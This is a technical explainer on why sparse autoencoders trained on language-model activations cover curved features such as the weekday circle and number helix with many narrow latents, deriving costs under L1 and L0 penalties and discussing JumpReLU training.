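# Why sparse autoencoders cover a curved feature with many narrow latents

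## What a sparse dictionary can do with a circle

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal signals of a larger one, usually a language model. At each layer, the larger network turns a piece of input into a long list of numbers, its activation vector. A single entry in that vector seldom means anything a person could name. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper attributes such mixtures to superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. This works as long as only a few features occur at once. An SAE is meant to undo superposition by rewriting each activation vector as a sum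 of a few directions from a long learned list, the dictionary.

That picture fits a feature that is one direction, present more or less strongly, but some features are curved. The days of the week, for instance, lie on a circle in the activations of several language models. Two directions span the circle's plane, so a small fixed group of dictionary entries could describe every day. Trained SAEs often instead spread the circle over many entries, each active on a short arc.

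### The autoencoder and its loss

Write $x$ for an activation vector. The encoder computes $n$ numbers from it, the latents:

$$z_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(w_i\cdot(x-b)+c_i\big), \qquad i=1,\dots,n,$$

where ReLU replaces a negative number by zero and leaves a positive one alone. The number $n$ is the width of the dictionary. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the latents:

$$\hat x = b+\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i(x)\,a_i .$$

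The vector $a_i$ is the atom that belongs to latent $i$, and $b$ is a bias that all inputs share. Training adjusts $w_i$, $c_i$, $a_i$ and $b$ to make the average of

$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\, S(z)$$

as small as possible over a large sample of activations. The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. $S$ measures how far the code is from sparse, and $\lambda$ sets how much error training will accept for a sparser code. With an L1 penalty $S$ is the sum of the latents; with an L0 penalty it is the number of latents above zero. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest latents on each input. Bricken and colleagues used L1, on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with widths from 512 to 131,072. Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues later added a learned threshold for each latent, the device behind JumpReLU.

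Because a latent never goes below zero, its atom can push the reconstruction one way only. Going the opposite way takes another atom.

The L1 penalty also needs a rule about the length of the atoms. Suppose training makes an atom ten times longer and divides that latent's $w_i$ and $c_i$ by ten. The reconstruction stays exactly the same, while the latent's contribution to the penalty falls to a tenth. Without a rule, training could shrink the penalty towards zero this way and gain no sparsity at all. Bricken and colleagues closed the loophole by holding every atom to length one. The April edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) lets the lengths vary and multiplies each latent by the length of its atom inside the penalty, so that the cost becomes $\lambda\sum_i z_i\|a_i\|$. These come to the same thing. Dividing each atom by its length, and multiplying $w_i$ and $c_i$ by it, turns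 an SAE of the April kind into one with unit atoms and identical predictions. Atoms have length one from here on. (An L0 penalty has no such loophole, since rescaling a latent does not change whether it is zero.)

### Features that lie on curves

A feature manifold is a feature whose values lie on a curve or surface in activation space, with similar values close together. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used SAEs to find the weekday circle. They grouped atoms that point in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the resulting shapes. In GPT-2 small they sorted about 25,000 atoms into 1,000 groups and inspected roughly half of the groups by hand. In the activations rebuilt from one group, the seven days lay in order around a circle. A group from an SAE on Mistral 7B gave the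 same result.

Models also use the circle. On prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Engels and colleagues moved the activation to a different day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this shifted the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole layer from a prompt about the other day.

Seven points on a circle could still be seven separate features that happen to sit in a ring. To test this, Engels and colleagues fed Mistral phrases like "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The early phrase was on the Sunday side of Monday and the late one on the Tuesday side, as one would expect if the model represents time continuously. This evidence is a plot, not a measured statistic.

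Numbers give a more complicated curve. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, modelled the activation for an integer $a$ between 0 and 99 as a fixed matrix applied to the list

$$\Big[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\Big].$$

With one period $T$ this is an ordinary helix, a circle that climbs along a line as $a$ grows. Their best fit uses periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, which all share one line. To check continuity, they fitted a helix of period 100 to the numbers that do not end in 3, then projected 3, 13, 23 and so on into it. Each landed roughly where it should, with 93 between 89 and 95. Removing the helix from GPT-J's activations damaged its addition about as much as removing the layer's activation entirely. On three of five other number tasks, though, a plain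 principal-component fit of the same size did better, so these models probably store more about numbers than the helix.

Such a shape has both an intrinsic dimension and an embedding dimension. The intrinsic dimension $d$ is the number of coordinates needed to say where on the manifold a point is. It is 1 for both the weekday circle, where the coordinate is the time of the week, and the number helix, where it is the number. The embedding dimension $K$ is the dimension of the smallest subspace that contains the whole shape. A circle centred on the origin has $K=2$ and an ordinary helix has $K=3$. The four-period helix has $K=9$, one for the line and two for each period, even though it is a curve with $d=1$. (On whole numbers $K$ drops to 8, because $\sin(\pi a)$ is zero at every integer.)

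### Strength as a further direction

A feature can also vary in strength. Chris Olah, in the July 2024 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, proposes that a multidimensional feature should still behave linearly, in that it adds to other features and its intensity acts as scaling. Scaling turns each point of the manifold into a ray from zero, and the whole manifold shrinks to zero as the feature weakens. A circle whose strength varies down to zero fills a disc, and one whose strength stays between two positive values fills a ring.

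The weekday data are close to this. In the groups that Engels and colleagues plotted, the circle usually appears in the second and third principal components. The first component is an intensity direction, and the circle widens along it, so they suggest thinking of the whole shape as a cone. Olah's rays form a cone when the circle's centre lies away from the origin, for example because all weekdays share a "this is a day" component. The embedding dimension is then 3 rather than 2.

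Here $d$ counts only the coordinates along the manifold, and strength is one additional coordinate. This section starts with the simplest case, a circle of fixed radius centred on the origin. Varying the strength mainly affects whether the encoder's thresholds can work at every radius.

### Two codes for one circle

Take the points $x=(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$ and let an SAE with no bias rebuild them.

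One code uses four latents. Their atoms point along the positive and negative directions of two perpendicular axes, and their values are the positive parts of $\cos\theta$, $-\cos\theta$, $\sin\theta$ and $-\sin\theta$. At 30 degrees, the latents for "right" and "up" are 0.87 and 0.5, and the other two are zero. The reconstruction is exact, and two latents are active at every point except the four where an axis meets the circle. The encoder can compute this code with each $w_i$ equal to its atom and each $c_i$ equal to zero.

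The other code spaces $n$ atoms evenly round the circle, at intervals of $\gamma=2\pi/n$. If a point lies between two neighbouring atoms, at an angle $\varphi$ past the first, giving the first atom the value $\sin(\gamma-\varphi)/\sin\gamma$ and the second $\sin\varphi/\sin\gamma$ rebuilds the point exactly. The code can also use only the nearest atom, which leaves a squared error of $\sin^2\delta$ for a point at angle $\delta$ from that atom. With 16 atoms, $\delta$ is at most 11.25 degrees and the average squared error is 0.013, against a squared length of 1 for the point. With 8 atoms, the average squared error is 0.050. These figures, like those in the table, were calculated directly and do not come from a published experiment.

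| Code | Latents | Active at a typical point | Share of the circle on which each latent fires | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two axes, both signs | 4 | 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Spaced atoms, two neighbours | 16 | 2 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Spaced atoms, nearest only | 16 | 1 | 1/16 | 0.013 |

The four-latent code is a dense code, in which a small fixed group of latents spans the manifold's subspace and is used for every point on it. The 16-latent codes are tilings, in which each latent fires on one region. The tiling density is the number of latents that cover the manifold, here 16. Reading a point's position from the dense code requires the values of the latents, whereas in the tiling, knowing only that latent 5 is active narrows the position to an eighth or a sixteenth of the circle. The latents of a tiled feature therefore look like separate, quite specific concepts when someone inspects them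 one at a time.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) call the dense code "subspace capture" in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, and limit it to at most as many atoms as the subspace has dimensions, which is two for the circle. But two atoms with non-negative latents reach only the wedge between them, so a circle around the origin needs more. In this report, a dense code may therefore use up to $2K$ latents, a positive and a negative one for each dimension.

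Two latents can reconstruct a circle only if the SAE uses its bias to shift the circle so that both latents fire on every point. Engels and colleagues trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on points drawn evenly from a unit circle, and with only two latents, the SAE learned this solution. It works for a dictionary with one feature to describe. In a large dictionary, the bias applies to every input, including those where the circle is absent, so the two latents would have to stay on permanently just to cancel it. When they gave the SAE ten latents, the bias went to about zero, the atoms spread out around the circle, and only some latents fired on each point. Training still used ten latents, although four would have been enough for an exact code.

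Dilution is the middle case, in which no small group of latents accounts for the whole circle and no single latent marks out a short stretch of it. For example, if 16 atoms are spread round the circle and six are active at every point, each fires on three eighths of the circle and nearly duplicates its neighbours. Bhalla and colleagues count dilution as a form of tiling, and use "shattering" for tiles that hardly overlap. In this report, "tiling" on its own means localised latents, and dilution is named separately. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and measured how many latents it takes to reconstruct known manifolds such as years, colours and temperatures. Reconstruction quality kept rising well past each manifold's embedding dimension before it levelled off, and they place current SAEs in the dilution regime.

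For a circle, the dense code is a special case of the tiling, the two-neighbour code with $n=4$. The two codes differ when the embedding dimension is larger. A dense code for the four-period number helix would have up to nine latents active at once, whereas a tiling could use one or two if the tiles are short, because the helix is locally a curve. Two neighbours can reconstruct a circle exactly but not this helix, so the tiling has some error, and it also needs many more latents.

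### Where the question arose

The puzzle predates its SAE version. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), Chris Olah and Josh Batson started from vision models. Earlier work had found about ten neurons in these models that each respond to curves in a particular range of orientations, although two neurons carrying the sine and cosine of the angle could have represented it. Olah and Batson built a toy network with a ring of features, in which each data point activates all the features within a chosen distance of a random angle, and varied that distance. They called the result "emergent discretization" and described it as extremely preliminary. At the shortest distances, they suspected that optimisation had failed.

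A few months later Bricken and colleagues reported that features split as dictionaries grow. A dictionary of 512 latents had one for base64 text (a way of writing binary data in ordinary characters), a dictionary of 4,096 had three, and one of 16,384 had many more. They conjectured that a large enough dictionary would recover an idealised list of features, and that smaller dictionaries give a coarser summary of that list. This may well be right for base64, where two of the three latents separated letters from digits and the third responded to strings that encode readable text. But a circle can always be divided into smaller arcs, so it has no final list of features for a larger dictionary to recover.

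Engels and colleagues supplied the first argument tied to the SAE's loss. If only two atoms spanned a circular feature, both would have to be active whenever it occurred. The sparsity penalty discourages this, so the dictionary will probably learn many atoms instead. The argument doesn't establish how many, or whether an L1 penalty, an L0 penalty and a TopK limit all favor this outcome. An SAE's encoder may also be unable to produce the code with the lowest loss. The task is to predict which code training will settle on and how finely it will divide the curve, given the penalty, the curve's shape and the dictionary's width, and then to check the prediction on trained dictionaries. An L1 penalty on the fixed-radius circle is the easiest case to start with.

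## Costing the circle under an L1 penalty

An L1 penalty depends only on the sum of the latent activations, whether one latent is active or twenty. Among codes that reconstruct a circle's points exactly, the one with the smallest total activation therefore has the lowest penalty, and geometry limits how small that total can be.

### The least an exact code can cost

Take a point $x$ and suppose that a code rebuilds it exactly, with no bias. Every atom has length one and no latent is negative, so the term $z_i a_i$ is a vector of length $z_i$. By the triangle inequality, a sum of vectors is never longer than their separate lengths added together:

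$$\|x\|=\Big\|\sum_i z_i a_i\Big\|\le \sum_i z_i .$$

So the activation sum is at least the length of $x$, and it equals that length only when every active atom points along $x$. The latents are like the steps of a walk from the origin to $x$, which add up to the straight-line distance only if every step heads directly for $x$.

A feature with a single direction reaches this minimum with one latent. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) calculate the loss for such a feature when its strength is always 1. With no latents the loss is 1, because the SAE reconstructs nothing. With one latent the loss is $\lambda$, and adding a second does not change it.

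A circle has points in every direction of its plane, so a dictionary would need infinitely many atoms, one for each direction, to reach the minimum L1 penalty at every point. With a finite dictionary, the penalty is higher for points between atoms. Adding an atom in a gap reduces this excess, so the L1 penalty favors tiling the circle with more atoms.

Extra atoms reduce the L1 penalty only if the data have points in the gaps between existing atoms. In the circles that Engels and colleagues reconstructed from GPT-2, the days of the week lie at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between them. Seven atoms reach the minimum penalty for these seven points, so an eighth would not reduce it. Four atoms on the axes would give an average penalty 1.27 times the minimum. Real weekday data are probably less tidy. In Mistral 7B, the same method found a "weekend" representation between Saturday and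 Sunday, and a "winter" one between December and January.

### How the cost falls as atoms are added

Now let the points fill the unit circle evenly, and place $n$ atoms round it at intervals of $\gamma=2\pi/n$. For a point at angle $\varphi$ past one atom, the two activations of the exact two-neighbour code add up to

$$\frac{\cos(\varphi-\gamma/2)}{\cos(\gamma/2)} .$$

At an atom this is 1, the minimum. Midway between two atoms it is $1/\cos(\pi/n)$, which is 1.41 for four atoms and 1.009 for 24. The average of the numerator over a gap is $\sin(\pi/n)$ divided by $\pi/n$, so the average activation sum over the whole circle is

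$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}.$$

This is 1.273 for $n=4$, 1.055 for $n=8$ and 1.006 for $n=24$. For a circle of radius $r$, each value is $r$ times as large.

No other combination of the same atoms has a smaller activation sum. Straight lines between neighbouring atoms form a regular polygon, and codes with an activation sum of at most 1 reach exactly the points inside or on it. The smallest activation sum that reproduces $x$ exactly is therefore the factor by which the polygon must be scaled up for its edge to reach $x$. A polygon with more corners lies closer to the circle, so it needs less scaling.

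Even spacing of the atoms is also best when the points are spread evenly. A gap of angle $\gamma$ adds $2\tan(\gamma/2)$ to the total L1 penalty around the circle. This quantity grows faster as the gap widens, so widening one gap adds more than narrowing another by the same amount removes. If the points are concentrated in one part of the circle, the best atoms are too, but less strongly. With many atoms, their density should be proportional to the cube root of the density of the points, so a stretch with eight times the density of points gets about twice the density of atoms.

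For larger $n$, the excess over the minimum is close to $\pi^2/(3n^2)$, so doubling the number of atoms cuts it to about a quarter. Every doubling lowers the average sum, but the reduction soon becomes very small. It is 0.218 from 4 atoms to 8, 0.042 from 8 to 16, and 0.010 from 16 to 32.

### Shrinkage and the total loss

Training doesn't aim for exact reconstruction. It minimises the squared error plus the penalty, and a slightly smaller latent can lower the total. Suppose that a single atom points along a feature of length 1. The loss is

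$$(1-z)^2+\lambda z ,$$

which is smallest at $z=1-\lambda/2$, where it equals $\lambda-\lambda^2/4$. This effect is called shrinkage. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives the example of an SAE with a single feature and $\lambda=1$, which reconstructs 1/2 where the right answer is 1. The formula gives the same value. A more general version by Wright and Sharkey, which *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) reports, puts the best activation for a feature of strength $g$ at $g-cd/2$, with $c$ for the L1 coefficient and $d$ for the dimension of the activation vector. The extra factor $d$ is what one gets by averaging the squared error over the entries of the vector instead of summing it.

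Trained SAEs also show shrinkage. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a test that keeps the decoder and the set of active latents fixed and adjusts only the latents' activations to reduce reconstruction error. The activations tend to grow in SAEs with an L1 penalty, but show no consistent shift in TopK SAEs. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeated the test. The L1 activations rose by nearly a quarter on average, which closed 91% of the gap in reconstruction.

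On the circle, two neighbouring atoms share the shrinkage between them. The best code then has an average loss of approximately

$$L(n)\approx\lambda\,\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}-\frac{\lambda^2}{4\cos^2(\pi/n)} .$$

The formula is approximate because, very close to an atom, the neighbour's latent shrinks to zero. At $\lambda=0.1$ this happens on about one twentieth of the circle, and the table accounts for this. These losses come from direct calculation with the best possible latents, not from trained SAEs.

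| Atoms | Average sum for exact reconstruction | Average total loss at $\lambda=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.654 | 0.1556 |
| 4 | 1.273 | 0.1224 |
| 8 | 1.055 | 0.1026 |
| 16 | 1.013 | 0.0987 |
| 24 | 1.006 | 0.0980 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.0975 |

Three atoms at 120 degrees to one another are enough for exact reconstruction, but they incur a high L1 penalty because the active atoms point far from $x$.

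With no latents, the loss is 1. The first four atoms remove 0.878 of it, and the next 20 remove only another 0.024. But that 0.024 is a fifth of the loss left after four atoms, so the tiling is clearly the better solution under the training loss. Almost all of this gain comes from a lower penalty. The reconstruction error is about 0.005 with four atoms and 0.0025 with 24, both tiny next to a squared length of 1, so the two SAEs rebuild the data almost equally well.

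### What a larger λ changes

Apart from the small shrinkage term, the loss is $\lambda$ times the average activation sum, so the reduction in loss from tiling grows roughly in proportion to $\lambda$. Going from 4 atoms to 24 lowers the loss by 0.0027 at $\lambda=0.01$ and by 0.024 at $\lambda=0.1$. At $\lambda=0.3$ the reduction is 0.060, somewhat less than three times as much, because shrinkage lowers the loss of the 4-atom code more than that of the 24-atom code.

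At each of these three values of $\lambda$, increasing the number of atoms from 4 to 8 achieves about 80% of the saving possible from adding more atoms. Increasing it to 16 achieves about 95%, and to 24 about 98%. A heavier penalty makes the saving curve steeper, but the curve still flattens at about the same number of atoms.

The penalty $\lambda$ still affects how many latents a circle gets. With $n$ atoms, adding one more lowers the loss by about $2\pi^2\lambda/(3n^3)$. If a latent could lower the loss by some fixed amount by representing something else, the circle should keep gaining atoms until the reduction from one more falls to that amount. This number of atoms grows as the cube root of $\lambda$, so a penalty eight times as heavy would double it. But a heavy enough penalty removes the feature altogether. At $\lambda=2$, the best activation for a feature of length 1 is zero.

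### Training on the circle

Michaud and colleagues ran the experiment that these calculations describe, training ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty to reconstruct points on the unit circle. They show results for 4, 8 and 24 latents. As the number of latents grew, the atoms packed closer around the circle, and the latents fired more sparsely, each on its own arc. The total loss fell, but only "slightly". They also report that the loss can keep falling until dozens of latents cover the circle.

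Both observations fit the calculation. At $\lambda=0.1$, the value that Michaud and colleagues used for their L1 experiments on spheres of other dimensions, the predicted losses for their three sizes are 0.122, 0.103 and 0.098. This would look like a slight decline on a plot that starts near a loss of 1. The calculation also accounts for where the loss levels off. The average activation sum is 2.3% above the minimum with 12 atoms and 0.14% above it with 48, so several dozen latents achieve nearly all of the possible reduction.

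The agreement is on the direction and rough size of the effect. The calculation assumes the best possible latents for each point, but an SAE computes its latents with one linear layer and a ReLU, which may not be able to produce the best ones. The predicted losses are therefore lower bounds on the loss of a trained SAE with evenly spaced atoms and no bias.

The calculation also explains why the ten-latent SAE of Engels and colleagues, trained with the same $\lambda=0.1$, used more than four atoms. The best ten-atom code has a loss of 0.1007, 18% below that of the best four-atom code. The loss does not penalize additional atoms, so training would favor using all ten even if the reduction were much smaller.

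### Is it the number of active latents that matters?

Engels and colleagues argue against a two-atom solution because both latents would have to be active at once. In that argument, the penalty is the number of active latents, but for their own Mistral SAEs they used a smoother penalty, the sum of the square roots of the latents.

The conclusion also holds for L1, but for a different reason. With two perpendicular atoms, the bias that minimizes the penalty makes the latents $1+\cos\theta$ and $1+\sin\theta$. Each averages 1, so the average activation sum is 2, twice the minimum. Two atoms at any other angle give a larger sum, so an L1 penalty strongly discourages the two-atom solution.

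The two-atom code has a high L1 penalty because much of what its latents contribute goes towards cancelling the bias. The number of active latents doesn't explain the penalty, since the 24-atom code also has two active latents at about 95% of points, and its activation sum is only 0.6% above the minimum. In the 24-atom code, both active atoms point within 15 degrees of $x$, so their contributions add up almost in a straight line. Adding atoms to the tiling lowers the penalty by bringing the nearest atoms closer to $x$, while the number of active latents stays at about two.

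For the same reason, L1 does little to prevent dilution, in which many overlapping latents are active at each point. Suppose six of the 24 atoms are active with equal values at a point midway between two neighbouring atoms. Their activations sum to 1.11, which is much closer to the 1.009 from using only the two nearest atoms than to the 1.41 at the midpoints of the four-atom code. If several atoms are identical, splitting one activation among them does not change the L1 penalty. Michaud and colleagues make this point about SAEs trained on a vision model, where some atoms were nearly the same as their closest neighbours. They could not tell from the similarity alone whether those latents were tiling a manifold or were just duplicates, which an L1 loss does not strongly discourage.

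The dilution that Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B is consistent with a penalty that discourages overlap so little. But it is weak evidence about L1 in particular, because their curve of reconstruction quality against the number of latents averages results from an L1 SAE and four other types of SAE.

### When two features occur together

The triangle inequality applies to the whole activation vector, not to one feature at a time. As well as tiling curves, an L1 penalty therefore favours using one latent for two ordinary features that always occur together. Suppose the two features have perpendicular directions and strength 1. With one atom for each, the activations sum to 2. A single atom along the diagonal between them has an activation of 1.41, the length of the combined vector, which is 29% less.

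An L1 penalty can favor atoms that stand for combinations of features even when the features' strengths vary independently. This differs from the case where two features always appear together at the same strength, since the data then contain nothing to show that there are two. Consider two pairs of features, with exactly one feature from each pair present at a time. Suppose the network stores each pair as opposite directions along its own axis, so that the activations are points $(\pm a,\pm b)$, with $a$ and $b$ drawn uniformly and independently between 0 and 1. Four atoms along the axes have an average activation sum of 1. Four atoms along the diagonals have an activation sum of $\sqrt2$ times the larger of $a$ and $b$, which averages 0.943. The diagonal atoms therefore reduce the average L1 penalty by nearly 6%, even though each one stands for a combination.

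In toy models with this structure, SAEs with an L1 penalty mostly learn the diagonals. Letting features sometimes occur alone makes the SAEs more likely to find the separate features, but not reliably. The activations in these models fill a square evenly, and the shape of a square doesn't determine whether its sides or its diagonals are the natural axes, so it is debatable whether the SAE has made a mistake. Michaud and colleagues list learning combined features as one reason why the firing rates of latents may not match the frequencies of the true features.

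The same effect determines whether the loss for a circle can be calculated separately, as it has been so far. Engels and colleagues trained SAEs with 64 latents on two circles in perpendicular planes, with only one circle present in each example. Every latent in use had an atom lying almost exactly in one of the two planes. In this case, each circle has its own tiles, and the loss splits into a part for each circle. If both circles were present in every example, the activation vector would have length 1.41, and the atoms that minimize the loss would point along particular combinations, such as a given day with a given month. With 24 positions on each circle, that takes 576 atoms, one for each pair of positions, instead of 48. A wide enough dictionary would reduce the activation sum by close to 30% by learning them.

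## Costing the circle when every active latent has the same price

An L0 penalty adds $\lambda$ to the loss for every active latent, whatever the size of its activation. A tiling in which two neighbouring atoms share each point is nearly ideal under L1, but under L0 its penalty is $2\lambda$ almost everywhere, the same as the four-latent dense code. Lowering the penalty means switching off one of the two latents and accepting some reconstruction error. SAEs trained with an L0 penalty usually use the JumpReLU activation, which gives each latent a threshold.

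### What the threshold does

In an SAE with a plain ReLU, one number, the encoder bias $c_i$, influences both whether a latent is on and how large it is. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, illustrate the problem with a latent whose encoder output is high when its feature is present and low, but sometimes slightly positive, when the feature is absent. The ReLU lets these small false positives through. Lowering the bias removes them, but it also subtracts the same amount from every genuine activation. JumpReLU separates the two decisions. Write $u$ for the encoder output before the activation function. Then

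$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_{\theta}(u)=\begin{cases}u & \text{if } u>\theta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

so a latent that clears its threshold $\theta$ keeps its full value. Rajamanoharan and colleagues train with the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the number of active latents. On Gemma 2 9B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, their SAEs reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK SAEs with the same average number of active latents.

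If a unit atom is the only one in use and the encoder output $u$ is the length of $x$ along it, switching its latent on lowers the squared error by $u^2$ and adds a penalty of $\lambda$. This lowers the total loss when $u$ is above $\sqrt\lambda$.

### Training a count

A count gives gradient descent nothing to follow. If $\theta$ changes by a tiny amount, the same latents stay on for almost every activation vector, so the loss does not change and its derivative is zero. The average loss over all the data does change smoothly, because a slightly higher threshold switches the latent off on a small fraction of inputs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive its slope:

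$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal L]}{\partial \theta_i}=\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,2\theta_i\,a_i\cdot(x-\hat x)\;\big|\;u_i=\theta_i\,\big]-\lambda\Big)\,p_i(\theta_i).$$

Here $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of encoder outputs at the threshold. The first term in the bracket is the error added when a borderline latent turns off, and $\lambda$ is the penalty removed. By convention, $\hat x$ counts a latent exactly at its threshold as half on. For a latent acting alone, the first term then equals $\theta_i^2$, so the slope is zero at $\theta_i=\sqrt\lambda$, which agrees with the rule above.

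To estimate this slope from a batch of data, they use a straight-through estimator. It keeps the sharp step in the forward calculation, but in the backward calculation it replaces the step's missing derivative with an invented one that is nonzero only when $u_i$ falls inside a window of width $\varepsilon$ around the threshold. Averaging over a batch gives a standard density-based estimate of the slope. A narrow window makes the estimate noisy because few inputs fall inside it, while a wide one biases it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues settled on $\varepsilon=0.001$ for data scaled to a mean square of 1. The sparsity penalty acts only on the thresholds, so the encoder weights and the atoms learn only to reduce reconstruction error on the inputs where their latents are on.

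Anthropic published a different recipe in January 2025. It keeps the JumpReLU but replaces the count with

$$\lambda\sum_i \tanh\big(c\,z_i\|a_i\|\big),\qquad c=4,$$

and lets the straight-through gradients reach all the parameters. The tanh function rises in a straight line near zero and then levels off at 1. With $c=4$, a latent at 0.5 pays 96% of the full price and a latent at 1 pays 99.9%, so this penalty is close to a count for all but the faintest latents. Anthropic had already tried a tanh penalty in a note of February 2024. It gave a better trade-off between active latents and recovered performance than L1, but many latents fired on a large share of inputs and were hard to interpret, and the team set it aside.

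The two recipes seem to behave differently in practice. The post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* reports that the original method needed about 2 billion tokens, that raising $\lambda$ had no visible effect for roughly the first billion, and that the method never worked in a toy model. The Anthropic version responded to $\lambda$ much as an L1 SAE does, and it worked in toy models too. This is one person's experience, but it matters for the evidence from Llama 3.1 8B, because Bhalla and colleagues trained their SAEs, including the JumpReLU ones, on 500 million tokens. If they used the original method, their JumpReLU SAEs may not have settled into the solution that an L0 penalty favours.

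The constant $c$ also matters, particularly on synthetic data with activations near 1. Michaud and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs on spheres with the tanh penalty at $c=0.1$ and $\lambda=1$. The penalty is then 0.0997 for one latent at 1 and 0.0999 in total for two latents at 0.5, whereas an L0 penalty would be 1 and 2. Their penalty was in effect an L1 penalty with $\lambda=0.1$, so those runs do not test the calculation that follows.

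### One latent or two

On the unit circle, the nearest atom alone leaves a squared error of $\sin^2\varphi$ for a point at angle $\varphi$ from it, and two neighbouring atoms leave none. Under L0 the cost of the point is therefore

$$\min\big(\lambda+\sin^2\varphi,\;2\lambda\big).$$

One latent gives a lower loss than two when $\sin\varphi<\sqrt\lambda$. This follows from the earlier rule, since the nearest atom leaves a residual of length $\sin\varphi$, and a second latent lowers the loss only if that residual is longer than $\sqrt\lambda$. Each atom is therefore the only active latent on an arc that extends $\arcsin\sqrt\lambda$ to either side of it. Outside these arcs, two latents are active.

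While the arcs are separate, each new atom adds one more of them and saves the same amount. Averaged over the circle, that amount is about

$$\frac{2}{3\pi}\,\lambda^{3/2}.$$

The arcs meet when $n$ reaches $\pi/\arcsin\sqrt\lambda$, or roughly $\pi/\sqrt\lambda$. This is about 31 atoms for $\lambda=0.01$ and 10 for $\lambda=0.1$. From then on every point uses one latent, and the price cannot fall below $\lambda$. More atoms can only reduce the error, whose average is

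$$\frac12\left(1-\frac{\sin(2\pi/n)}{2\pi/n}\right)\approx\frac{\pi^2}{3n^2}.$$

As before, the losses below are calculated for the best possible latents.

| Atoms | Circle coded by one latent, $\lambda=0.01$ | Average loss, $\lambda=0.01$ | Circle coded by one latent, $\lambda=0.1$ | Average loss, $\lambda=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13% | 0.0192 | 41% | 0.1729 |
| 8 | 26% | 0.0183 | 82% | 0.1458 |
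| 16 | 51% | 0.0166 | 100% | 0.1128 |
| 32 | 100% | 0.0132 | 100% | 0.1032 |
| 64 | 100% | 0.0108 | 100% | 0.1008 |
| No limit | 100% | 0.0100 | 100% | 0.1000 |

At $\lambda=0.01$, going from 8 atoms to 16 lowers the loss by twice as much as going from 4 to 8, because it adds twice as many arcs. Once there are enough atoms for the arcs to meet, the average error is about $\lambda/3$ and the average loss about $4\lambda/3$. This is two thirds of the possible reduction from $2\lambda$ to $\lambda$. Doubling the number of atoms again brings it to about 92%.

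On an evenly filled circle, moving an atom does not change the average loss as long as the arcs do not overlap and no gap between atoms reaches 180 degrees. If the points are denser in some places, the first atoms should go there. For the weekday heptagon, seven atoms pointing at the seven days give a loss of exactly $\lambda$ per day with no reconstruction error, about half the loss from four atoms on the axes.

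### What a higher price changes

Raising $\lambda$ widens the arc over which each atom lowers the loss, from 5.7 degrees on either side at $\lambda=0.01$ to 18.4 degrees at $\lambda=0.1$. The number of atoms needed to fill the circle therefore falls by a factor of 3.2. The loss reduction per atom rises by a factor of 32, because each atom removes an active latent with a larger penalty over a longer arc.

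The arcs are widest at $\lambda=0.5$, where each extends 45 degrees either side of its latent's direction and four latents cover the circle. Above $\lambda=0.5$, activating two latents gives a higher loss than activating none, which gives a loss of 1. At $\lambda=1$, even a perfectly aligned latent no longer lowers the loss.

For a circle of radius $r$, the squared error is $r^2$ times as large, so $\lambda/r^2$ replaces $\lambda$. Anthropic's 2025 recipe gives a rough idea of where real SAEs fall. Anthropic scales the data so that the average length of an activation vector is the square root of its dimension, and suggests 20 as a reasonable value of $\lambda$. Suppose the vectors have 4,096 entries and a circular feature accounts for 1% of the squared length. Then $r^2$ is about 41, $\lambda/r^2$ is 0.49, and four atoms cover the circle. A feature with 10% of the squared length would need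 14. The feature sizes are assumed, but these examples suggest that an L0 penalty may divide a weak feature quite coarsely and a strong one finely.

The straight stretch of the loss curve also affects how many latents the circle should get when each latent could instead lower the loss by a fixed amount elsewhere. If that amount exceeds $\frac{2}{3\pi}\lambda^{3/2}$, the circle should stay at the few atoms it needs for exact reconstruction. If the amount is smaller, the circle should get enough atoms to fill it, plus more until the saving from the next one, about $2\pi^2/(3n^3)$, falls to that amount. This saving does not depend on $\lambda$, so once the circle is full, a larger $\lambda$ adds no atoms, whereas under L1 the number grows as the cube root of $\lambda$.

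### Where the saving comes from

The term $\pi^2/(3n^2)$ also appeared under L1, where it measured surplus activation and was multiplied by $\lambda$. Here it is reconstruction error, with no $\lambda$ in front. Unlike L1, an L0 penalty does not depend on the sum of the activations. Two atoms 170 degrees apart need activations of 5.7 each to reconstruct the point midway between them, but the penalty is still only $2\lambda$. L0 also causes no shrinkage, because the best value for a single latent, $\cos\varphi$, is the one that minimises the error. Until the circle is full, all of the benefit of tiling comes from switching off the second latent.

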